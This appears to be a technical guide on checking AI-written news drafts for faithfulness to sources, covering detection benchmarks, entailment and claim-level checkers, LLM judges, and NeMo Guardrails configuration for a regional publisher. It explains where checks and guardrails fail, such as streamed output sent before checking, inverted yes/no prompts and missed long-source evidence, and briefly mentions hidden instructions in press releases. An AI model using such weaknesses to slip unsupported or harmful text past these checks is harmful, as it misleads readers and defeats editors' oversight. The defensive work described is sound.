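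These flags are errors only if the aim is factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right aim for summaries, and a publisher that allows only what is in the minutes would want many of the same flags. Minutes also contain far more than a one-word reference, so fewer true details should be missing from them. The danger is mixing the two criteria, for instance by having editors label test drafts for truth and then counting it as an error when a faithfulness checker flags a true detail that isn't in the minutes.

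### Why a score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, extend this point from labels to whole benchmarks. They argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark as a pair, and compare benchmarks in three respects. Provenance is where the errors came from. Models may have made them in normal use or under conditions that encourage mistakes, or researchers may have planted them. Typology is which kinds of error the labels distinguish. Granularity is the unit that gets a label, such as a whole response, a single claim or a marked stretch of text.

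Even the choice of unit and measure can change a score. In one illustration, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, named entity or sentence.

Belikova and Rykov also used 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them with everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to match exactly, and 0.75 on the researchers' own measure, which accepts any mark that lies inside a reference passage. They demonstrate an obvious weakness in this measure, which gives a perfect score for marking a single character in each passage.

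A vendor's figure for "hallucination detection" therefore means little to the regional publisher by itself. A tool that is good at finding planted errors in chatbot answers may be poor at finding the mistakes a model makes with council minutes. It also matters whether the tool judges the whole item or each claim. A verdict on the whole item is enough to block it, but an editor repairing it needs to know which claim failed.

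### Which standard suits which publication

Strict faithfulness suits items based on official records, such as council decisions, court lists and company results. An editor can check every claim against one document, and readers lose little if the item omits details that aren't in it. The main objection is that such an item repeats the official version, including its mistakes, so strict faithfulness is a poor standard for reporting meant to challenge that version.

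For items based on press releases, the publisher should add the rule about attribution, because the source stands to benefit from its claims. Repeating "the company said" in every other sentence can be clumsy, but without attribution the publisher presents advertising claims as its own.

Match reports and features need background. A report strictly faithful to a list of goals and bookings would be dull, and it could not mention that the scorer had been out injured for a year. The publisher can allow such details if they come from a second approved source, such as the club's records, and check the text against both sources, but someone then has to keep those records up to date.

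Health advice, product recalls and voting information need to be complete as well as strictly faithful. A recall notice that names a heater but omits the batch number contains no unsupported claim, yet it could leave a customer using a dangerous heater. These texts usually have only a few essential facts, so a publisher can check for each one.

Factual correctness is the natural standard for general explainers and quiz answers written without a source, because a faithfulness check has nothing to compare them with. It also takes the most work to check, since somebody has to research each claim. *Orbit AI* (2026) warns that a response can contain the expected answer and add unsupported claims, so checking only the main point is not enough. It is often less work to find a reliable source first and have the model write from it.

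## How faithfulness checks work and how often they err

A publisher checking 10,000 items a day against any of these standards needs software that compares each draft with its source. A short example shows how the methods differ.

- **Source:** "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to delay the Mill Road housing scheme until a flood survey is done. Councillor Reyes opposed the delay."
- **Draft:** "The council rejected the Mill Road housing scheme 7 to 4. Councillor Reyes backed the delay."

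The draft has the right council, scheme, councillor and figures, but the wrong decision and the wrong position for Reyes. It contains four claims:

| Claim in the draft | What the source supports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on the Mill Road housing scheme | It voted on delaying the scheme | Supported |
| The vote was 7 to 4 | 7 to 4 | Supported |
| The council rejected the scheme | It delayed the scheme until a flood survey | Contradicted |
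| Reyes backed the delay | Reyes opposed the delay | Contradicted |

Some people would call the third claim unsupported rather than contradicted, since a council that delays a scheme may still reject it later. Either label should stop the draft. The second claim passes only because splitting the draft into claims separated the vote count from the decision, and the combined claim "The council voted 7 to 4 to reject the scheme" would fail.

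### Why shared words prove little

The simplest checks measure how many of a draft's words appear in its source. Here, 14 of the draft's 16 words (88%) do, and the other two, "rejected" and "backed", are its errors. An accurate version could read "Members put the Mill Road homes on hold pending flood checks, against the wishes of Reyes." Only seven of its 16 words (44%) appear in the source, so any threshold that stops the false draft would also stop the accurate one. Embeddings have a similar weakness, because text about backing a delay and text about opposing it cover the same subject.

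High overlap with the source can even be a warning sign. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested simple detectors on HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote the false texts. The false answers to questions shared more wording with the source than the true ones, so the researchers scored high overlap as suspicious. One overlap measure then ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. For summaries, the figure was 56%, barely better than guessing.

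### Comparing sentences

An entailment checker uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "Councillor Reyes opposed the delay" and "Councillor Reyes backed the delay", the model should put the probability of entailment near zero, even though the sentences differ by only one word.

Early attempts gave the model a whole article and a whole summary at once. This worked badly because developers had trained NLI models mostly on pairs of single sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, solved much of the problem by breaking up both texts:

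1. Split the source and the draft into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair of one source sentence and one draft sentence.
3. For each draft sentence, keep the highest entailment probability, which is the best support found anywhere in the source.
4. Average these values to get a score for the draft.

In one example, a summary had two accurate sentences and a false one. The NLI model gave a 0.91 probability of entailment when it received the full article and summary together. When each summary sentence was scored separately, the best support was 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the method identified the false sentence. The last step averaged these scores to 0.67, which partly obscured the error that the minimum of 0.04 would have shown.

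The Mill Road draft would probably fail whether the check used the average or the minimum sentence score, since both of its sentences are false. But suppose an editor corrects the first sentence and the full item has eight sentences. If seven of them score 0.95 and the one about Reyes scores 0.05, the average is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the item would pass on its average score but fail on its minimum. A single false sentence lowers the average less in a longer item.

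Taking the minimum can flag an accurate item because of one wrongly low score. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of accurate sentences, independently of each other, it would flag 34% of accurate eight-sentence items. Faujdar and Kadvani compared the minimum with the average on 2,000 summaries. The minimum had the higher F1, 65% against 62%, but the average ranked summaries better, putting a false one above a true one 68% of the time against 63%. A publisher that wants to stop an item over one invented claim should still prefer the minimum, and work on making the sentence scores more accurate.

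AlignScore, from 2023, follows nearly the same steps. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) explains that it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens instead of sentences, which gives the model more context. Its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including inference, question answering and paraphrase. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) describes a Russian version with overlapping chunks, so a fact near the end of one chunk is less likely to lose its context. Both versions average the sentence scores at the end, which can hide a false sentence.

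### Asking questions of both texts

Another family of methods generates questions, answers each one separately from the source and the draft, and compares the answers. For "What did the council do with the scheme?", the source gives "delayed it" and the draft gives "rejected it". Both give the same answer to "What was the vote?"

The errors these methods catch depend on the questions they use. Questions that covered only the vote and the name of the scheme would reveal nothing wrong with the Mill Road draft. These methods were also slow. In tests by Laban and colleagues, two of them processed 23 and 34 articles a minute, while SummaC processed over 430 on the same graphics processor.

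Questions written from the source can reveal omissions, which a plain faithfulness check cannot do. For example, "How long will the delay last?" has an answer in the source ("until a flood survey is done") but none in the draft. A publisher with a completeness rule could ask a fixed set of such questions about every council item.

### Checking one claim at a time

A sentence can contain several facts, so many checkers test individual claims. Software, usually a language model, first splits the draft into claims. A checker then compares each claim with the source, and the draft passes only if every claim does. This is as strict as taking the minimum score over sentences, but it uses a smaller unit.

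*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small model for checking faithfulness. Its developers generated synthetic training examples to teach it to verify every fact within a claim and to combine evidence from several sentences. The model beat earlier specialised checkers and cost far less to run than a large language model.

Splitting claims into smaller ones is most useful for showing an editor which one failed. It does little for accuracy on short claims. Si, Wang and colleagues (*FaithLens*, 2025) had GPT-4.1 split the claims in 12 test sets before other models checked them. MiniCheck's average score rose from 80.7 to 80.8, and GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9.

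Longer texts benefit more. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker, which combines the answers of three models, on news summaries of several sentences. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of those models alone, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. The checker corrected 15 of that model's mistakes, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time.

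Splitting can also introduce errors. "Reyes backed it" can't be checked until someone replaces "it" with "the delay". And as the Mill Road table showed, a figure can pass the check once it is separated from the false statement it belonged to. A careful splitter keeps a vote count with the decision.

### A language model as judge

A publisher can also give a general language model the source, a claim and an instruction. *ThinknCheck* (2026) contains a typical prompt, which its developers used to generate training data. The model must decide whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document", and give brief reasoning followed by YES or NO. For the first Mill Road sentence, good reasoning would be that the vote was to delay, which is not a rejection, so the answer is NO.

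The same prompt also describes the model as having "access to a wealth of information". A publisher should leave that line out, because it encourages the model to use outside knowledge. The experiments by Valjakka and colleagues showed that such wording can change a judge's verdicts considerably.

Examples can make a judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, which gives the judge summaries of the same article by several other models, along with the errors people found in them. Its verdicts agreed with human labels notably more often than those of existing automated methods. The method works well for a benchmark with a fixed set of articles. The regional publisher gets new minutes every day and has no labelled summaries of them, so it could only give the judge examples from older meetings, which would probably help less.

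Vectara, which sells a faithfulness classifier called HHEM, argues in *HHEM 2.1* that language-model judges are slow and expensive. It also warns of an "echo chamber" when one model judges text from another that may share its mistakes. Tests by Si and colleagues support the claim about expense, since 1,200 checks cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about 10 cents with their own small model, FaithLens. At those rates, checking five claims in each of 10,000 drafts a day would cost about $640 a day with GPT-5.2 and $4 with FaithLens. The echo-chamber risk is harder to assess, but a publisher can reduce it by choosing a judge from a different developer than the writing model's.

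### Marking the words that fail

Some detectors label every token in the draft as supported or unsupported and join neighbouring unsupported tokens into passages. On the Mill Road draft, a good detector would highlight "rejected" and "backed", showing the editor which words to check.

The human markings that Belikova and Rykov compared show that people often disagree about where an error begins and ends. This hardly matters to a publisher, as long as the editor looks at the right sentence. Omissions are a bigger problem because there are no words to highlight when the text leaves out, for example, a flood survey.

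Newer checkers also give reasons for their verdicts. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) trains a checker on examples that include the evidence, the type of error, a justification and a correction. FaithLens writes an explanation with each verdict. Its training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right answer. People who compared 120 of its explanations with GPT-4o's found FaithLens more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. A persuasive explanation can still accompany a wrong verdict, so the editor also has to check the source document.

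### Agreement between drafts tests something else

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no source text. It has the generating model answer the same prompt several times and checks whether the answers agree. The idea is that invented details vary more between answers than facts the model has learned.

Comparing several drafts of the same text measures how stable the model's answers are, which is only indirect evidence of whether the source supports them. If "delayed" appeared in nine of ten drafts about Mill Road and "rejected" in the other, the odd one would stand out. But if the model misread the minutes in the same way every time, "rejected" would appear in all ten and the check would find no disagreement. The method also multiplies the computation needed to generate the text. It is most useful for text written without a source, and a publisher that has the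 minutes would do better to compare the draft with them.

### How often current checkers are wrong

The best recent results come from two test sets that mostly overlap. The first, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. For the second, Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and added HoVer, a set of claims that require several steps of reasoning. They reported macro-averaged F1 over the two labels.

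The table gives some of their results in percent and the cost of 1,200 checks. The council column covers summaries of city council meetings, which are the closest match to the regional publisher's work.

| Checker | Average of 12 tasks | Council meetings | HoVer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | 87.2 | 82.9 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 79.8 | 82.9 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | 91.4 | 80.0 | $1.20 |
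| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | 77.8 | 74.9 | – |
| AlignScore (0.4B) | 75.6 | 76.5 | 73.3 | – |

FaithLens's developers ran this comparison themselves, and a lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. Training had a much clearer effect, since Llama 3.1 8B, the general model they started from, averaged 56.3. The ranking also changes with the task. On council meetings, DeepSeek's model was four points better than FaithLens and almost twelve better than GPT-5.2.

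The public LLM-AggreFact leaderboard keeps the original labels and scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A coin toss would score 50%. An early leader, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, outperformed much bigger models, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. By 15 November 2026, the top five were all "decision models", a new kind that answers set questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The best, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%.

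Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore also scored 79.5%, on 29,320 claims. Two decision models check each claim, and a general model checks it too unless both rate it as supported with high confidence. The system counts evidence against a claim only when two of the three models agree. The researchers, who sell the system, fixed its settings before running the test and published every verdict.

These scores are lower than those of Si and colleagues partly because the measure is different and partly because of the labels. Earlier researchers had judged 9.1% of the examples in the original LLM-AggreFact and HoVer ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled, so some of the errors on the leaderboard are due to wrong labels. The cleaned version deals with the ambiguous and mislabelled examples. Scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. SummaC's 74.4% balanced accuracy in 2021, for example, came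 from different news datasets that were easier to summarise and had labels of uneven quality.

A publisher can learn more from the two rates that make up balanced accuracy than from their average. The next table compares GauntletScore with the better of its two decision models working alone, again in percent.

| Test set | Kept by GauntletScore | Caught by GauntletScore | Kept by one model | Caught by one model |
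|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of council meetings | 88.1 | 72.7 | 97.3 | 64.7 |
| News summaries of several sentences | 95.0 | 57.9 | 97.4 | 36.8 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 64.9 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 75.1 |
| Wikipedia sentences and their citations | 71.2 | 92.7 | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Text written from supplied passages | 84.9 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 78.9 |
| Average of all 11 sets | 81.9 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 66.6 |

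On average, one of the best published checkers misses almost a quarter of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 18% of supported ones. On the council meetings, the stricter GauntletScore caught 109 of 150 unsupported claims, while the single model caught 97. But GauntletScore also wrongly flagged 74 of the 622 supported claims, while the single model wrongly flagged 17. A publisher with editors on duty may accept the extra false alarms, but one that blocks flagged items automatically would lose many good ones.

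Combining models did not clearly beat using one strong model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general model inside GauntletScore scored 79.6% alone and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The combination was better at identifying easy cases. When both decision models classified a claim as supported with high confidence, which happened for 20% of the claims, they were right 98.7% of the time. A publisher could skip the expensive model for those claims.

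Faithfulness checks that run on an ordinary laptop do much worse on summaries than on answers to questions or dialogue. Faujdar and Kadvani measured how often such checks gave a false text a higher risk score than a true one. Their best combination, an NLI model with embedding similarity, did so 87% of the time for answers to questions, 75% for dialogue and 57% for summaries. The NLI model tended to miss fluent false claims, such as a wrong birthplace for a company, and to flag very short correct answers, such as "two".

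### Error rates of the models that write the drafts

The value of a check also depends on how often the writing model makes mistakes. Vectara measures this on a leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them difficult texts such as technical manuals. Each model summarises every article using only the information in it. HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

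According to figures Hobbs and Hinson quote from the leaderboard, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on 22 October 2026. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. When Vectara introduced the current test in late 2025, several models known for their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

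Those percentages come from a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose HHEM caught 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 5% of faithful ones. A model that was unfaithful 5% of the time would then score about 9%, and more than half of its flagged summaries would be faithful. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that trained detectors like HHEM struggle on FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries with human labels. Capable models may also draw more inferences, which the leaderboard's prompt forbids even when they are correct.

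The regional publisher's rate may well be lower, because a 120-word item contains fewer claims than a summary of a long manual, and Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles. But a 6.5% rate would mean 650 unfaithful items a day, far more than the 100 breaches of all kinds in the earlier example. The publisher needs to measure its own rate before relying on either number.

### Where checks fail on real sources

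A faithfulness checker can miss evidence when its input leaves out part of a long source. In Faujdar and Kadvani's summary test, the NLI model was first given only 800 characters of each source, while the median article had 3,458. Doubling the limit raised its ranking score from 57% to 63%, but doubling it again lowered the score to 58% because the text became longer than the model could handle well. Splitting the source into chunks, as SummaC does, raised the score to 68% but required about 20 times as many model runs. On their laptop, checking 10,000 drafts would take roughly 14 hours instead of 43 minutes. The chunked version still covered at most 8,000 characters of the source and six sentences of the summary.

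Stronger checkers also lose some accuracy on longer sources. The better of GauntletScore's decision models scored 80% on sources under 200 words and 75% on those of 800 words or more, though the two groups contain different datasets, which may explain part of the drop. Publishers can test whether a check misses the end of a long source by adding a claim to an accurate draft that only the source's last page contradicts, and seeing whether the check flags it.

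None of these methods checks whether the system retrieved the right source, so a false draft can pass if it matches the wrong minutes, and an accurate claim can fail if the system fetched the wrong page. Improving the entailment model won't fix this, but ordinary software can help by comparing the committee and meeting date in the draft with those at the top of the document.

**Claims that need several passages.** "Reyes was on the losing side" follows only from both source sentences together, since the first shows that the delay passed and the second that Reyes opposed it. SummaC compares the claim with one source sentence at a time, so it may find no support in either. Larger chunks solve this when the sentences are close together, but in real minutes the vote and the debate may be pages apart. MiniCheck's training examples address this weakness, and the HoVer column in the first table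 suggests that newer models handle such claims better still.

Faithfulness checkers can be sensitive to how a number is written and can miss misspelled names. For a source that put the Blue Ridge Mountains at "about 2,000 ft", AlignScore gave a claim with "2,000 ft" a score of 0.98 and the same claim with "2000 ft" a score of 0.02. It also gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Wang and colleagues, who found these cases, trained a new version on deliberately altered names and numbers. It gave the "2000 ft" claim 0.86 and the sentence with the misspelled name 0.44.

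A separate rule for numbers isn't an easy solution. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the figures in a claim with those in the source. In the cases the rule decided, it stopped 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones. It also wouldn't flag the Mill Road draft, where 7 and 4 are both correct.

**Negation and swapped sides.** Changing one word, such as "backed" to "opposed" or "granted" to "refused", can reverse a summary's meaning. GauntletScore caught some news summaries that had swapped two sides, which its decision model missed. Council minutes are harder to check because motions can be negative. For example, "A motion to refuse permission was lost 7–4" doesn't mean that the council granted permission, which may have needed a second vote. Publishers of council news should include correct and incorrect versions of sentences like this in their test cases.

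Strict checkers also reject claims that the source supports. GauntletScore wrongly rejected 29% of the supported claims in the Wikipedia set. Most of the errors sampled from that set were rejections over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail, though AI agents rather than people reviewed the sample. A newspaper that rewrites official language into plain English can expect many such flags.

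### Commercial checks and their thresholds

Companies sell these methods as grounding checks. The customer sends a source and a draft and gets back a score or a label. Vectara offers HHEM this way, along with a tool that tries to correct unsupported text. GauntletScore returns grades such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" and "Leans true". In their benchmark, Hobbs and Hinson counted a claim as supported only if it was "Confirmed". A publisher that also accepted "Probably true" would get fewer false alarms but miss more errors than in the published results.

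Vectara's cutoff of 0.5 is a convention for ranking models and has no special meaning for a newspaper. A score of 0.5 represents a different risk depending on whether it comes from HHEM, AlignScore or an NLI model, and one product's scores may shift between kinds of text. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using examples they kept out of the final test. The regional publisher could do the same for council items and match reports, using a few hundred drafts of each that its editors have checked against the source.

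## Programmable rails in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, runs a publisher's chosen checks and thresholds on every draft and acts on the results. It does this with programmable rails, which are rules that a developer writes outside the model and that a separate program, the runtime, enforces. For example, one rail might hold any draft that the minutes don't support, and another might give a fixed reply when a reader asks for investment advice.

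Because the rule is outside the model, the publisher can read it, edit it and keep it after switching models. But the rail often relies on a language model or a classifier to check the text, and that check can be wrong.

### Five types of rail

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sorts rails into five types according to when they run.

| Rail type | When it runs | Possible use for the regional publisher |
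|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the request reaches the model | Reject a request that contains an objector's email address |
| Retrieval | After the system fetches its sources | Mask telephone numbers in the agenda papers |
| Dialog | After the runtime interprets a chat user's message | Give a fixed reply to a request for investment advice |
| Execution | Before and after custom code runs | Check a query to the council's planning database |
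| Output | After the model writes its text | Compare the draft with the minutes |

A publisher without a chat window mainly needs output rails. It can leave out dialog rails, and it has little use for input rails if its own staff write the prompts. Retrieval rails are more useful because outsiders write many of the sources. Eight of the 11 ready-made retrieval rails listed in NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* find or mask personal data. Another runs a classifier of the publisher's choice, which could look for instructions hidden in a press release. Execution rails matter only if the system runs custom code, such as a database search, while it prepares an item.

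### Colang and the three dialog steps

Developers write dialog rails in Colang, a language that NVIDIA designed as a mix of English and the programming language Python. Colang 1.0 has three main kinds of block, which define user messages, bot messages and flows. A flow sets out which message should follow which. If the regional publisher added a chatbot to its website, it could write its investment rule like this:

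```text
define user ask for investment advice
  "Should I buy shares in Tarnside Foods?"
  "Is now a good time to sell my tobacco shares?"
  "Which local companies are worth investing in?"
```

define bot decline investment advice
  "We can't give investment advice."

define flow investment advice
  user ask for investment advice
  bot decline investment advice
```

The phrase "ask for investment advice" is a canonical form, a short standard description of what a message means. The three quoted questions are examples of it. The runtime stores embeddings of the examples so it can quickly find the ones most similar to a new message.

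Suppose a reader types "Would Tarnside be a safe place for my savings?" Rebedea and colleagues describe three steps that lead to the reply:

1. **Find the canonical form.** The runtime retrieves the most similar examples, five in the paper's sample prompt, and shows them to the model with their canonical forms. The model then writes a canonical form for the new message, which here should be "ask for investment advice".
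2. **Choose the next step.** If a flow matches that form, the runtime follows the flow. If none does, the model writes a next step, using similar flows as examples. A travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets could improvise a similar one for flights.
3. **Produce the reply.** If the developer has written a message for this step, the runtime sends it word for word. Otherwise the model writes one.

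Developers can therefore fix some of the process, but not all of it:

| Step | What the developer fixes | What the model guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical form | The examples | The form of each new message |
| Next step | The step, if a flow matches | The step, if no flow matches |
| Reply | The wording, if a message exists | The wording, if none exists |

Even a perfectly written rule can fail if the model mislabels the question in the first step. If the model describes the reader's question as "ask about a local company", the investment flow never starts, and the model may answer the question itself.

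NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes a setting that saves a model call in the first step by using the canonical form of the closest example. This setting relies entirely on similarity, which often fails to separate advice about shares from news about them. Another setting has the model predict all three steps in one call, which is faster but may lower quality. With separate calls, the 2023 version took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary reply. A publisher that only checks finished articles doesn't use dialog rails, so it avoids the extra time and expense.

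### What the 2023 tests measured

Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit with now-obsolete models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a rail depends on the model it uses.

The researchers tested the dialog steps on 231 messages from bank customers, which fell into 77 categories. With all the available examples, text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right canonical form for 77% of the messages. Its accuracy was 65% with three examples per form and 50% with one. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 38% because it tended to word its forms differently, but it scored 73% when the researchers also accepted forms with a similar meaning.

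The NeMo Guardrails paper evaluates the safety rails on 200 prompts from two sets collected by Anthropic. Half had been especially effective at drawing harmful answers from language models, and the other half were genuine requests for help. An input rail and an output rail each prompt a model with a yes-or-no question.

| Model | Rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
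| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | nearly 99% | 2% |

The "None" rows count the models' own refusals. The rails made a large difference to the weaker model, but gpt-3.5-turbo already refused most of the harmful prompts, so the rails improved its result by about six prompts out of 100. The rails blocked 2% of helpful prompts, but the rate may be higher for a newspaper, because the test used ordinary requests for help, which are easier to tell from harmful ones than a court report that quotes a threat.

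The fact-checking rail prompts a model to judge whether the evidence entails the answer. Rebedea and colleagues tested it with MS MARCO, a set of questions with source passages and answers. They used text-davinci-003 to rewrite correct answers into similar ones that the passages didn't support, then tested the rail on equal numbers of each. Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo judged about 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors were planted in short answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rail would work on council items.

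The hallucination rail compares several answers with each other, as SelfCheckGPT does, instead of checking them against a source. The researchers tried it on 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. On its own, gpt-3.5-turbo identified the false premise or hedged its answer for 65% of them, and the rail raised this to 95%, a difference of six questions. None of the 20 had a correct answer, so the test could not measure how often the rail would flag a correct one.

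### Version 0.24 and its two engines

By late 2026, the toolkit had become largely a way to run and combine other checks. Version 0.24 has 33 built-in rails, including Llama Guard, Google's text moderation and Cisco's AI Defense. Many can run at more than one point, so a developer has 78 named checks to choose from.

The toolkit has two engines for running checks. The original engine, LLMRails, runs all 78 checks through Colang. Version 0.21 added IORails, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. IORails is faster because it runs input and output checks without Colang, but it supports only 59 of the 78.

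IORails cannot run any retrieval rails, and it lacks seven of the 35 output checks. Six of those seven need the retrieved documents, which IORails does not pass to its checks. A publisher that wants to use the built-in source checks to compare drafts with minutes therefore needs LLMRails. By default, the toolkit switches to LLMRails when a configuration requires it and logs the reason.

Version 0.24 also changed how checks return results. Previously, a check could return True or False, but True meant "safe" in some checks and "unsafe" in others, so each check's result had to be interpreted separately. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* replaces this with three explicit results: allow, block and transform. A check can attach a reason and details such as a score. There is no result for sending a text to a person, so the publisher's own software has to pass blocked drafts to an editor.

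Rails can run one after another or in parallel. If three checks take two seconds each, checking a draft takes six seconds in sequence and about two in parallel. But if one rail rewrites the text, for example by masking a telephone number, while another reads the original, the second rail's verdict applies to an outdated version. IORails therefore runs rewriting rails first and turns off parallel running when a configuration contains one.

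When checks run in parallel, the first rail to block ends the process, so an editor doesn't get a complete list of faults. A publisher that wants every result has to run each check separately.

For published text, the most useful addition is a function called `check()`, which runs the rails on finished text without generating anything. According to NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails*, it returns a status (PASSED, MODIFIED or BLOCKED), the resulting text, and the name of the rail that blocked the text, if any. The publisher can therefore write its drafts with any system and use the toolkit only to check them.

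Red Hat, which sells a packaged version of the toolkit, warns in *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* that sending requests to the model through the guardrails service may change or drop parts of the request and the response. This is another reason to keep writing and checking separate.

### A configuration for the housing story

The regional publisher could check its council items for safety, investment advice and support from the minutes. The toolkit's ready-made topic check works only on input, so this configuration uses a general output check with a separate question for each rule. The first file, `config.yml`, names a model and lists the rails in order:

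```yaml
models:
  - type: main
    engine: openai
    model: gpt-5.5

rails:
  output:
    flows:
      - self check output $variant=safety
      - self check output $variant=investment_advice
      - self check facts
```

The second file, `prompts.yml`, contains the questions:

```yaml
prompts:
  - task: self_check_output $variant=safety
    max_tokens: 2048
    content: |-
      Draft: {{ bot_response }}
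      Does the draft insult or threaten anyone, or tell readers
      to do something dangerous? Reports of what other people
      said or did are allowed.
      Answer [Yes/No]:

  - task: self_check_output $variant=investment_advice
    max_tokens: 2048
    content: |-
      Draft: {{ bot_response }}
      Does the draft advise readers to buy, sell or keep an
      investment? Reports of what others did or were advised
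      to do are allowed.
      Answer [Yes/No]:

  - task: self_check_facts
    max_tokens: 2048
    content: |-
      Evidence: {{ evidence }}
      Draft: {{ response }}
      Does the evidence support every claim in the draft?
      Use only the evidence, not outside knowledge.
      Answer [Yes/No]:
```

The runtime replaces the names in double braces with the draft and its source. In a chatbot, the model labelled `main` writes the replies. Here it only answers the three questions, because `check()` generates no text of its own and the file specifies no other judge. Like any judge, it should preferably come from a different developer than the model that wrote the draft.

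The publisher's software then calls `check()` with two messages. One contains the draft, labelled as an assistant's message so that the output rails run. The other supplies context by setting `relevant_chunks` to the text of the minutes, as in NVIDIA's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and `check_facts` to True. The source check described in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* runs only when `check_facts` is True.

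Suppose the minutes record "Resolved: that permission be granted (7–4)" for 40 homes on Mill Lane, and the draft reads "Councillors approved 40 homes on Mill Lane by seven votes to five." The item should go through these steps:

1. The safety question gets the answer "No", so the draft continues.
2. The investment question also gets "No", and the draft continues.
3. The source question gets "No" because the minutes record four votes against. The toolkit converts this to a score of 0, which is below its threshold of 0.5, and blocks the draft.
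4. The publisher's software receives BLOCKED and the name of the source check, and puts the draft in an editor's queue.
5. The editor changes "five" to "four" and resubmits the item. This time the answers are "No", "No" and "Yes", the result is PASSED, and the publishing system releases the story.

"No" is the right answer to the first two questions but not to the third. The meanings of "yes" and "no" are easy to confuse, especially when using old examples. The 2023 paper's output prompt asked whether a text was "legal, ethical and not harmful", so "yes" meant that it was acceptable, but the current output check blocks a text when the answer is "yes". A publisher that pasted the old question into the current check would block acceptable drafts and pass harmful ones.

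When a rail blocks a draft, `check()` returns a status along with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." Software that uses the returned text without checking the status would publish the refusal as a news story.

NVIDIA describes its sample questions as a starting point, and they suit a chatbot better than a newspaper. The longer sample for output requires text to be "helpful, polite, and non-controversial", and many planning stories would fail that requirement. Personal data checks need similar care. In Red Hat's example, a rail that looks for people's names blocks the sentence "My name is John Smith". An output rail with the same setting would block every item that names a councillor.

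The source question covers the whole draft at once, which is reasonable for 120 words, but a longer report may need a separate check for each sentence. The toolkit can also use dedicated faithfulness models, including AlignScore. With three questions per item, 10,000 items a day already need 30,000 model calls. The publisher could reduce the cost by using a smaller model for the simpler questions. It could also use a guard model for the safety check, but the prompt would then have to name that model, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*.

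### Why streaming makes checks weaker

By default, the toolkit checks the whole reply before showing it to the user, but developers can choose to stream the reply in pieces. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default piece is 200 tokens. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous piece, so that it covers sentences that cross the boundary.

NeMo Guardrails can either hold each piece of text until it passes the check or send it before the check runs. Amazon's guardrail layer offers the same choice but holds the text by default, whereas NeMo Guardrails sends it at once. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves it to the developer's application to deal with any unsuitable text the user has already seen.
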